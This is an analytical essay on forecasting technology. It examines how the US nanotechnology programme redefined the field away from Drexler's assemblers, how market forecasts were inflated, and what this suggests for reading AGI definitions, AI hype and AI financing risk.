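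An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the argument matters. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that a technology can't be built within fifty years. Suppose also that eminent experts declare a technology impossible in 80 percent of the cases where it can't be built in that time and 40 percent of the cases where it can. Hearing such a declaration raises the forecaster's probability to 67 percent. Now suppose the expert has an argument that meets all the conditions above, and that such arguments turn up in 80 percent of the cases where the technology can't be built but only 2 percent of the cases where it can. The probability rises to 98 percent instead.

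Finding the flaw in an expert's refutation removes a reason for doubt but gives no reason to expect the technology soon. A reader in 2003 who recognized the flaw in Smalley's fingers argument, and therefore accepted Drexler's date of 2015, would have made a worse forecast than one who believed Smalley.

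## How the National Nanotechnology Initiative changed what nanotechnology meant

While Drexler and Smalley argued about chemistry, the US government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research it called nanotechnology, and hardly any of it concerned assemblers. Drexler and many of his supporters concluded that established scientists had taken the word and the money for themselves. That would be sociological capture, in which people with other aims take over a field's name, funding or standards of judgement from its founders. Budget figures, drafts of a law and a trade group's newsletter show that something like this happened, though in stages and for more than one reason.

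### From staff meetings to a national programme

The programme began in November 1996, when staff from several federal agencies decided to meet regularly and compare their plans for nanometre-scale research, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an outside review of the programme. In September 1998 they became an official working group under the White House science office. The group ran workshops and published an expert panel's survey of laboratories around the world. In March 1999 its representatives proposed an initiative with a budget of half a billion dollars for fiscal year 2001.

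President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had given his talk. In the speech, which Strange Loop Canon's *A Progress Check* quotes, Clinton credited Feynman with asking what people could do if they could put each atom exactly where they wanted it. A picture of the Western hemisphere made of gold atoms hung behind Clinton.

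The Initiative has no research budget of its own. As the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains, it coordinates agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and each pays for projects that serve its existing mission. Their combined nanotechnology spending rose from $270 million in fiscal year 2000 to $464 million in 2001. For 2002, President Bush asked for $485 million, and Congress approved about $605 million. The total for fiscal years 2001 to 2015 was about $20.9 billion, with a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

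To add up such totals, the White House budget office had to define which research counted as nanotechnology. It chose research "at the atomic, molecular, or macromolecular levels", at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, on structures that have new properties because they are small. An accountant can apply this definition to a list of grants, but it doesn't mention building anything by positioning molecules.

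### What counted as nanotechnology

Chemists had worked with molecules of this size for generations, and materials scientists and chipmakers were already working at the same scale, so the new rule counted all this work as nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy lists carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes) and scanning tunnelling microscopes as covered by the official definition, although none of them lets anyone program the manufacture of large objects.

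The budget table in the 2002 review shows how much of this work existed before the Initiative. Agencies reported spending $255 million on nanotechnology in fiscal year 1999, and the $270 million they spent in 2000 equalled nearly 60 percent of the total for the programme's first year. Some officials who ran the programme told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 percent of the $140 million increase in 2002, or $35 million to $42 million, still came from agencies reclassifying or reallocating research they already funded. Most of that year's increase was therefore new money, but scientists did not have to change direction to receive it.

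Researchers quickly adopted the word, and the number of National Science Foundation grants with titles beginning "nano" rose from the low tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003. That year a scientist on the Berkeley city council reassured colleagues about a planned laboratory, telling them that nanoscience was existing science hyped to get federal money. "You can't swing a dead cat these days without hitting something called 'nano,'" he added. The journalist Howard Lovy, who reported the remark on his blog NanoBot (2003), objected that researchers at the laboratory were planning new work with nanotubes. Both men could be right, because the label could cover both existing and new research.

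Ari Requicha, who studied molecular robotics at the University of Southern California, thought the definition was both too broad and too narrow. It included thin films, which he did not consider nanotechnology, and excluded the placement of single atoms, such as the 35 xenon atoms that spelled "IBM", because an atom is smaller than a nanometre. His complaint about thin films is harder to answer than the one about atoms, which is debatable because the budget office's wording includes "the atomic" level.

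The rule didn't stop scientists from proposing research on assemblers, but nobody running the programme had to show progress towards one. The Initiative could meet almost all of its goals without anyone learning to place a reactive molecule. The plan for 2002 to 2006 promised ten new research centres, a terabit memory chip working in a laboratory and more accurate monitoring of contaminants in air, water and soil. The goal closest to Drexler's was to make fast measurements that would provide "a blueprint for the development of nanomachines", with a target date of "after 2006".

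Meanwhile, the old description remained in use. In May 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) still told Congress that nanotechnology worked "through the control of matter atom by atom, or molecule by molecule". That November, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke on the House floor of moving from an age of miniaturisation to "an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, argued from such remarks that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's technology, not in stain-resistant trousers. A few speeches cannot establish what most members believed, but they do show that some members who voted for the money had a different technology in mind from some of the people who received it.

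### The study that Congress did not order

In 2003 Congress set out to establish the National Nanotechnology Initiative in law. According to a House Science Committee summary, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute spoke in favour of molecular manufacturing at a hearing that April. In May the committee sent the full House a bill that included the review her side wanted.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* called for a "study on molecular manufacturing" within three years. Reviewers would examine the existing technology, identify the main barriers and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they would estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. A separate safety study would cover self-replicating machines, encryption and the use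 of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. The only objections in the debate came from members who wanted a more formal way to study effects on society, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Nanotechnology Bill Heads to the Floor* (2003). The Senate's version, which its commerce committee approved in June, did not include such studies and set up two research centres instead.

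Negotiators then merged the two bills. The Senate passed the result on November 18 and the House on November 20, and President Bush signed it on December 3 (U.S. Congress, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, 2003). The act still provided for a feasibility study, but the subject was now "molecular self-assembly". Chemists already knew that self-assembly worked, and it is how the virus in Drexler's test-tube example forms. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, an ally of Drexler's, compared the new study to an inquiry into whether integrated circuits are feasible.

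At first even people who followed the subject closely could not tell what had happened. Lovy thought that supporters of molecular manufacturing had reason to celebrate, while Tim Harper and Paul Holister of the consultancy Cientifica assumed that someone had made a careless mistake. Then Lovy compared the text with the House bill and concluded that the wording was deliberate. The next day he found a newsletter in which the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for the field, noted with satisfaction that the bill "does not develop an elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing". Harper and Holister changed their minds too. They wrote, in a newsletter excerpted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, that sources who "could certainly be expected to know" had confirmed Lovy's account.

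The Alliance's director, Mark Modzelewski, told the reporter James Pethokoukis that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", though he agreed that scientists already knew self-assembly was possible. Pethokoukis's article appears in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. Modzelewski later mocked people who blamed a "devious cabal". But according to The New Atlantis, another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked the staff of Senator John McCain, the commerce committee's chairman, to have the study removed. Modzelewski had testified to the Senate on nanotechnology in 2002 and later joined the technical group that advised the president's science council on the programme.

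The effect of the lobbying is less clear. The Senate bill had never included the feasibility study, so negotiators might have dropped it anyway. They also cut other things, including funding levels for the National Institutes of Health. But if they had accepted the Senate's version, there would have been no feasibility study. Instead, somebody kept the study and changed its subject to one with a known answer. That is hard to explain as ordinary bargaining, although a staff member who didn't understand the terms could conceivably have done it.

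For forecasters, the biggest loss was the estimated timeframe. The House bill would have required a National Academy of Sciences panel to estimate publicly, in about 2006, when molecular manufacturing might arrive, or to explain why it could not do so. Drexler, Freitas and others gave dates throughout this period, but no independent body ever gave one to compare with theirs.

### What the 2006 review found

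The National Research Council's committee looked at molecular manufacturing anyway. At its first public workshop, in February 2005, two officials advised it to stick to a few subjects that mattered to the Initiative and to leave more distant possibilities alone. *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) describes how the members reacted. Alan Goldstein of Alfred University said that if the committee ignored molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!" Another member thought that a revolution in how people make things was the reason the country had an Initiative.

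The committee interpreted its assignment on self-assembly broadly enough to include Drexler's proposal. It found that his calculations rested on accepted science, but it doubted the predicted error rates and speeds. It also found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform or which line of research would lead to one. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

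Drexler and Smalley could each have quoted the committee in support of their views, since it did not call assemblers impossible but gave no sign of expecting them soon. Drexler's own summary, which The New Atlantis reprinted and considered fair, concludes that research in this direction "deserves support". That is slightly more favorable than the committee's wording, which described the sort of research that would be appropriate and set no budget for it.

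The government did not set up a programme to act on the committee's recommendation. In January 2010 Adam Keiper, the journal's editor, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that no federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, including the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. He may have overstated this slightly, because in 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had begun to support work at the company Zyvex on patterning silicon with a microscope tip.

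The way the Initiative worked made that outcome likely. It had no money of its own to assign, and no agency's mission included building an assembler. Proposals had to go through review panels drawn from existing fields. At the 2005 workshop, Requicha called these panels "extremely conservative", and Harry Lipsitt, a committee member, wondered what the National Science Foundation would do with a proposal so radical that it "had no peers" to review it.

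### Why the assembler dropped out

In his 2004 paper *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler blamed a coalition of people who depended on the funding. He argued that the coalition's leaders misunderstood the original vision, distrusted its promise and feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their budgets. In his account, they therefore tried to narrow the field to exclude the idea that had launched it.

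J. Storrs Hall, the *Wired* panelist who predicted an assembler by 2010 and later became president of the Foresight Institute, gives a more general explanation in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*. He takes it from Machiavelli, who wrote that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who prospered under the old system. Hall argues that a large central fund gives established scientists reason to relabel their work and to discredit the newcomer whose idea attracted the money. He thinks central funding often slows technology down in this way.

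Officials tell the story of the Initiative without Drexler. The National Research Council's 2006 history begins in the mid-1990s, when better methods of studying and handling matter at the nanoscale led agencies to start talking to one another. In *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023), Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation, who helped to found the Initiative, credits a series of discoveries and a "transforming vision formulated in 1999". On this account there was nothing to capture, because the programme had its own origins.

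Richard Jones also rejected the idea of a hijacking, calling it "hugely misleading at almost every point" in a reply to Keiper. He argued that Feynman had offered a loose set of ideas, some of which had since come true in ordinary electronics, and that Drexler deserved more credit for originality than the story gave him. The historian Patrick McCray largely agrees with Jones. His *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013) describes nanotechnology as mainly a way of organising research across separate fields, and gives a later American programme to map the brain as another example.

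The order of events helps to decide between these accounts. The size range dates from 2000, when Clinton was still borrowing Feynman's language and one of the programme's official challenges called for materials "correct at the atomic and single-molecule level". Leaders who wanted to exclude the assembler would be unlikely to have advertised the programme this way. The open hostility came later, after Bill Joy's warning in April 2000, with Smalley's article in 2001 and the Alliance's lobbying in 2003. So the definition probably diluted the original goal before anyone set out to exclude it.

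That dilution can explain most of the funding. Thousands of chemists, physicists and materials scientists had projects ready to fund, while perhaps a few dozen people were working seriously on assemblers. If agencies fund good proposals in proportion to the number they receive, the larger group gets nearly everything, even if nobody intends to exclude the smaller one. But dilution does not explain the 2003 Act. There is direct evidence of deliberate exclusion there: a clause was rewritten, the change was celebrated in a newsletter, and an official admitted asking for it.

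Fear of a public backlash is less evident in the text of the law. If the lobbyists wanted to keep frightening ideas out, they only partly succeeded. The signed Act still ordered a study of responsible development that covered self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The Act also told officials to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity". Congress thus asked experts to consider how to control self-replicating machines but not whether anyone could build them. Fear may have motivated Smalley and some officials more than it motivated the people who edited the bill.

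Honest doubt about the science surely mattered too, though few scientists seem to have looked closely. Harper and Holister summed up their contacts' views in a newsletter that the Foresight Institute reprinted. These views ranged from Smalley's dismissal to acceptance that the idea was feasible in principle. Few contacts dismissed it outright and many were sceptical, but "familiarity with the subject matter seems to be pretty superficial". Even a sceptic who had read little could have had a good reason not to fund assemblers, because supporters of assemblers had not explained what to fund. NanoBot (2005), an entry on Lovy's generally sympathetic blog, agreed with critics that the Foresight Institute had failed to show how to get "from nanopants to nanobots". The institute began work on its roadmap with Battelle only in 2005, five years after the Initiative started.

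Phoenix told the 2005 workshop that quantum computing and molecular manufacturing were both interesting theories at an early stage and deserved similar respect. An anonymous commenter on Keiper's report disagreed because physicists had already run small quantum algorithms, and British researchers were receiving more than £10 million over five years to go further. Nobody had performed a basic step of mechanosynthesis with the tools described in *Nanosystems*, and the commenter knew of nobody who had even proposed an experimental programme for it. The comparison counts against Hall's theory in its general form, since central funders did support a radical technology when researchers brought them experiments. But established physicists led the work on quantum computing, so it had fewer of the enemies that Hall describes.

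Jones also pointed out that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States. The quarrel between Drexler and his critics hardly mattered in China, Japan or South Korea, and a trade group in Washington had no power over their budgets. Yet governments there did not try to build assemblers either. This suggests that lobbying was not the main obstacle, although those governments may have copied the American definition along with the American programme.

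Drexler's supporters have a good case that others took over the name "nanotechnology", and a fair case that those people used their position to block a review. Their claim about the money is weaker, because no large budget for assemblers existed before 2000 and Congress might have given much less to a programme that promised only assemblers. Whether more money would have brought assemblers closer depends on how well researchers can position reactive molecules in the laboratory.

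In October 2003 Drexler was still willing to share the word "nanotechnology" with other kinds of work. He told Lovy that Intel's newest chips counted as nanotechnology under the official definition, and asked, "Are you afraid of your laptop, other than because of the operating system?" By 2013, in *Radical Abundance*, he had given up the word and was calling his own idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

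### How AI's vocabulary has shifted

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg revived the phrase in the early 2000s because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean programs for narrow tasks. They needed a new name for their field's original goal, much as Drexler later did.

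Since then the meaning of AGI has moved with the purpose of whoever defines it:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of levels in 2023, on which the chatbots of that year already counted as "emerging" AGI.
- OpenAI and Microsoft had a private agreement that tied AGI to systems able to earn at least $100 billion in profit, The Information reported in 2024. In 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

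Like the budget office's size range, the $100 billion profit figure gave administrators something they could count but described the technology poorly. A company could earn that much from a product that does a few jobs very well, or lose money on a system that can do almost anything.

A forecaster who asks for "the date of AGI" may therefore get answers about several different events. A company can announce success early by using a loose definition. Critics can also tighten the definition by deciding, each time a program masters a skill, that the skill never required intelligence. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AGI was "not a super useful term", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was already writing about "powerful AI" instead.

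Governments have changed their terms too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

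These changes affected the work less than the new names suggest, though they resemble the rewriting of the 2003 Act. Both bodies continued to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A few months after its renaming, the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on how to keep advanced AI under human control, one of the earliest concerns in writing about AI safety. The American renaming came closer to a change of purpose, since the Commerce Secretary presented it as a break with regulation. In nanotechnology, the name stayed the same while its meaning changed, which is much easier for an outsider to miss.

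The word "alignment" may be a nearer parallel. Writers on superintelligence used it for the problem of ensuring that a machine far more capable than people has goals that are safe for them. Companies now also use it for training a chatbot to be polite and follow instructions. Much of that training could help with the older problem, but a forecaster can't tell from a rising "alignment" budget how much anyone is spending on the older problem.

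### When believers control the money

AI differs from nanotechnology most clearly in who controls the funding. The agencies behind the Initiative had their own missions and no interest in assemblers. In AI, companies that attract enormous investment say openly that they want to build what the field's founders had in mind in the 1950s. OpenAI was founded in 2015 to build general AI that would benefit humanity, and Legg, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with a similar ambition.

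AI did go through a period more like the Initiative's. After funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, many researchers avoided grand claims and worked on narrow problems such as recognising speech, often under names like "machine learning". Some of that work, on neural networks, led back towards general systems. Nanoscale technology has so far done much less to advance the assembler, because researchers don't learn how to hold and place a reactive molecule by making a better sunscreen. A field that drifts towards near-term work can therefore still reach its original goal if that work happens to produce the right tools.

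The Alliance's members and Smalley stood to gain if people thought assemblers were impossible. In AI, believers are in charge, so a forecaster has to worry about the opposite bias. The head of an AI company can gain if people think general AI is close, because the belief helps attract investors, staff and government attention. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, he was both unusually well informed and an interested party. Because of his interest, he might have written much the same thing if the evidence had been weaker. The forecast may still be right, but a forecaster learns less from his statement than from the company's test results.

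Other groups have interests too. An organisation that campaigns on AI risk may find it easier to raise money when the danger seems near. An academic who has spent a career on a rival method, or a company selling a narrower product, may prefer forecasts with later dates. Discounting everyone with a stake would leave almost nobody who knows the subject.

A more useful question is what a person would lose by disagreeing with the people around them. A materials scientist who publicly supported assemblers in 2003 risked being associated with what Modzelewski called science fiction. Peter Diamandis, a member of the 2006 review committee and an adviser to the Foresight Institute, spoke of a "stigma" on such research. Other scientists' silence was therefore weak evidence that they had examined the idea and rejected it.

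When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Kokotajlo continued to predict very powerful AI within a few years, so a wish to raise the value of OpenAI's shares cannot explain his forecast. He has since become well known for such forecasts, which gives him a different stake in them.

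Forecasters can also protect themselves against changing definitions by writing down, before they give a date, what a machine must do to count. They can quickly test the definition by checking whether existing work already meets it. The Initiative's definition fails this test because $255 million of research met it in 1999. A forecast about "a device that bonds 1,000 molecules at chosen sites with fewer than ten errors" would have passed, and the government could not have made it come true early by redefining "nanotechnology".

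A fixed definition can still become outdated. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on when a "weakly general" AI would appear, defined as a single system that could pass four tests. One test took its standard from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended. It is safer to name a person or panel with nothing to gain from either answer to decide such cases.

A forecaster who expected assemblers to arrive sooner because nanotechnology spending had passed a billion dollars a year was counting money for sunscreens and memory chips. Spending on positioning reactive molecules, the relevant figure, was close to zero. AI forecasters likewise need to separate spending on training and studying general systems from spending on products that are merely labeled AI.

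Private opinion is also worth collecting, because people may answer more freely when they are anonymous. In 2003, the scientists Harper and Holister contacted dismissed molecular manufacturing outright much less often than readers of Smalley's articles would have expected. Congress would have learned a good deal from an anonymous survey that also asked scientists how much of *Nanosystems* they had read, and the survey would have cost far less than the study Congress decided not to order.

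## Market forecasts, public fears and the money they moved

Expectations about nanotechnology affected the field whether or not they were accurate. Promises of huge markets attracted governments, investors and young scientists, while stories about runaway machines attracted campaigners. Both gave researchers reasons to be careful what they said in public. AI now attracts far more money than nanotechnology ever did, along with similar promises and fears, so forecasters need to know how much they can learn about a technology from the boom around it.

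### The fear of runaway machines

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories, and because their products might copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

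Joy had read *Engines of Creation* years earlier, but physicists had reassured him that the machines it described might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when he heard that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. He expected it to become very profitable within a decade and to draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology, so he thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. His fear depended partly on a market forecast that turned out to be wrong. Molecular electronics did not become a large industry, and no one had built an assembler by the end of 2020.

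Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, brought the fear to a wider audience. In it, a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny machines that reproduce, learn and hunt people.

Scientists had started to distance themselves from Drexler well before this. Edward Wolf, the spokesman for a national nanofabrication laboratory at Cornell, told Platt (1993), in *Nanotech*, that nanotechnology "has been oversold" and that he had not thought Drexler's work important enough to read. In MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), Mark Reed of Yale complained that no experiment had confirmed any of Drexler's ideas, and Donald Eigler, who had arranged IBM's xenon atoms, said Drexler had had no influence on nanoscience. These researchers objected to exaggerated promises. Joy's essay gave them a second reason to keep their distance,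 and Smalley's "never" followed in 2001.

Fear probably had less effect on federal funding than Piper (2013) suggests in *Nanotech's Troubled Past*. Piper describes the heated exchange between Drexler and Smalley, and writes that "in this charged atmosphere" Congress played safe and gave its whole budget to conventional chemistry. But Congress finished passing the 2003 Act eleven days before Smalley's remark about frightened children appeared in print, and federal agencies had been funding the same kind of research since 2000.

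The public does not seem to have been very frightened either. *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003) cites an internet survey that found great enthusiasm for the benefits and relatively little concern about the risks. In another, preliminary study, 32 percent of Americans and about 54 percent of Europeans said they did not know about nanotechnology, and most of the others expected it to improve their lives. Roco helped to run the US programme and had a reason to report good news, but the budgets support his account. Worldwide government spending on nanotechnology rose from about $430 million in 1997 to about $3 billion in 2003, a period in which Joy's essay and *Prey* were published.

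Concern about risks redirected some of this money. In 2003 the US programme spent about $30 million on social and educational research and $50 million on research relevant to the environment, together about a tenth of its budget. Some of that paid for student fellowships and research on cleaning up pollution, so the amount spent on studying dangers was smaller.

Campaigners meanwhile turned their attention to existing products. In its 2003 report *The Big Down*, the campaign organisation ETC Group argued that most research on nanoscale materials had "largely evaded regulatory scrutiny". The Congressional Research Service reported that at least one campaign group had called for a moratorium on new products containing synthetic nanoparticles, and in 2014 a committee of the European Parliament backed a draft report proposing a moratorium on nanomaterials in food. By then, stories about nanobots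 had become less common. In *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (Physics Today, 2013), the toxicologist André Nel said that nanotechnology had caused no disease or major environmental damage, though he wanted more work on safety.

Smalley and his allies responded to public fear by denying that the machine people feared could exist, whereas the leaders of AI companies have warned of the danger themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on to raise enormous sums. Their warnings may be sincere, but they also advertise how powerful the companies' products could become.

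### The trillion-dollar forecast

In March 2001 the National Science Foundation published a forecast that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Roco (2001) explained in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* that the estimate used information from industry and covered products that nanotechnology would affect. At an assumed output of $500,000 per worker, a market of that size would need two million workers. Roco also described worries in large companies and several countries about "not losing the train this time", after they had been slow to enter biotechnology or information technology.

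The $1 trillion forecast spread quickly. O'Reilly's *Boom, Bust, and Nanotechnology*, written for readers looking for the next boom, presented it as growth from almost nothing to $1 trillion in fifteen years. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* describes promoters who told investors that a company needed only 0.1 percent of such a market to sell $1 billion a year. According to The Conversation's *The BS and the science of nanotechnology*, most experts realised that the story about nanotechnology was more marketing than science but went along with it because it promised funding.

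Other forecasters soon produced larger totals, mainly because they counted the full price of anything that contained nanotechnology. In its 2007 report, the consultancy Cientifica gave the example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. The whole $100 goes into the market total, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Lux Research would similarly have counted the price of every Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. Nanowerk pointed out that nobody measures the market for colour pigments by adding up the price of everything painted.

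Lux's later forecast, in Lux Research's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009), was 21 percent lower because of the recession, but still came to $2.5 trillion. A much smaller figure appeared the next year in a report that counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices, which Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) welcomed as more honest. These forecasts were all for 2015:

| Forecast | What it counted | Total for 2015 |
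|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 2001 | Products that nanotechnology would affect | $1 trillion |
| Cientifica, 2007 | Full price of products, with semiconductors | $2.95 trillion |
| Cientifica, 2007 | Full price of products, without semiconductors | $1.5 trillion |
| Lux Research, 2009 | Full price of products | $2.5 trillion |
| *A Realistic Market Assessment*, 2010 | Nanomaterials, tools and devices only | $26 billion |

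The smallest figure counts only sales of materials, and IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* objected that these are only one measure of economic impact. Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, gave the example of a new catalyst that makes fuel cells cheap enough for cars. Such a catalyst could greatly reduce a country's oil imports while earning very little for its makers. Adding up the prices of the cars would not measure that benefit either. If a nanoparticle coating makes buyers willing to pay $50 more for a $25,000 car, nanotechnology has contributed $50 of value, and a market report that counts the full $25,000 is mostly counting value that came from the car industry.

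### How the forecast came true

By official count, the trillion-dollar forecast for 2015 was met two years early. The National Science Foundation's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014) announced that a Lux survey had found more than $1 trillion of revenue from nano-enabled products in 2013. The agency and the office that coordinates the national programme had paid for part of the survey. The announcement, which Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* reproduces, gives totals of $339 billion for 2010 and $731 billion for 2012. In December 2015, the Congressional Research Service still gave Congress the 2012 figure and described most of the products on sale as incremental improvements, such as faster processors, lighter car parts and stain-resistant clothes.

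Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*, gives a longer series of estimates, in which revenue grew about 27 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, 53 percent a year from 2010 to 2013, and 14 percent a year from 2013 to 2020. The total passed $1 trillion during the three years of fastest growth. Sales may really have jumped in those years, or the surveys may have started to include more products.

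Computer chips contributed part of the growth. By Roco's figures, revenue from chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres rose from about $90 billion in 2010 to $350 billion in 2020. Much of this revenue would probably have arrived without any nanotechnology programme, since chipmakers were already shrinking their circuits. Roco's estimate of 2.38 million workers in 2013 would also meet the forecast of two million, but he again calculated it by dividing revenue by $500,000, so it is not an independent check.

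*Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) describes a narrower count, which the national programme commissioned from outside consultants. They found that companies clearly in the nanotechnology business had contributed $67 billion to $83 billion to the US economy in 2022, or $268 billion to $297 billion if chips were included. Roco's estimate for the United States in 2020 was $750 billion. He puts the US share of world revenue at about a quarter, so multiplying the consultants' totals by four gives a rough world figure. Without chips, it is about $300 billion, which would mean the forecast had still not come true seven years after its deadline. With chips, it is slightly more than $1 trillion.

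Other forecasts of this kind did worse. In 2007 Nanowerk reported that Lux expected roughly $1.5 trillion for 2010, more than four times what Lux's survey later found for that year, although the two counts may have covered different products. By 2014 Lux was forecasting $4.4 trillion for 2018, but Roco's estimate for 2020 is about $3 trillion.

None of these totals is evidence about assemblers. Nanowerk noted that no market report covered machines that build things atom by atom, because nobody could put a value on them. The National Science Foundation could have announced the same success in 2014 even if physicists had proved assemblers impossible. Drexler and Pamlin complained that the inflated statistics had shifted people's high expectations of assemblers onto research that could not fulfil them, and that outsiders were then disappointed. The complaint is fair, though Drexler's own promises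 had helped to raise those expectations. Tim Harper, whose consultancy had published the largest forecast in the table, came to agree with the critics about the numbers. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, he wrote that the phrase "nanotechnology market" was "close to meaningless" if it included everything from cosmetics to solar cells.

### What the hype cycle can and cannot predict

The best-known description of booms like this one is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research company Gartner, introduced in 1995. It is a curve that shows people's expectations of a technology over time. Expectations climb to a peak after an early demonstration, then collapse when products disappoint. They recover slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off as it becomes ordinary. Every year Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies on the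 curve.

Researchers who compared the curve with data found that it fits some technologies much better than others. In 2010 Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer found that many technologies on Gartner's charts did not move along the curve as the model implies. In 2013 Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the peaks and declines had quite different shapes. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016, which included more than 200 technologies. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had even roughly followed the expected path, and about 50 had appeared for only one year.

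Nanotechnology also follows more than one curve. US federal spending fell after its 2010 peak, while reported revenue kept growing. The number of research papers published each year rose about 11.5-fold between 2000 and 2020, by Roco's count. Interest in assemblers rose, then fell and didn't recover. If an analyst had correctly said in 2004 that nanotechnology was at its peak, investors would not have known which of these was about to decline.

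The curve describes how publicity often behaves, but it has little use as a forecast. Nobody can be sure that expectations have peaked until they have fallen, and the curve does not specify how long any stage will last. Its last stages also assume that the technology eventually works. Gartner does estimate how many years each technology needs to reach the final stage, and it marks some as likely to become obsolete first. Those predictions are forecasts, but they come from the analysts' judgement rather than the shape of the curve.

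### Valuations, revenue and capability in AI

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the AI boom was making the financial system more fragile. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies. The Bank put these companies' total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so the chipmaker reports higher sales although no outside customer has paid for anything.

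People who compare AI to earlier bubbles often conflate forecasts of AI companies' valuations, their earnings and their systems' capabilities. Gizmodo's *Remember when nanotech was the next big thing* points out that Sam Altman has promoted AI in much the same language that the investor Steve Jurvetson once used for nanotechnology. That is a reason to distrust the sales pitch, but promoters can use the same language whether or not a product works.

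A company's value can fall sharply without any bad news about its technology. Suppose investors value a company on profits that they expect to begin in 2030, and they discount future money by 10 percent a year. If the same profits begin in 2033 instead, the company's value today is multiplied by

1 / 1.1³ = 0.75

A three-year delay therefore removes a quarter of the value, and a company with large debts might go bankrupt while it waits. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, included late profits among the risks of AI investment.

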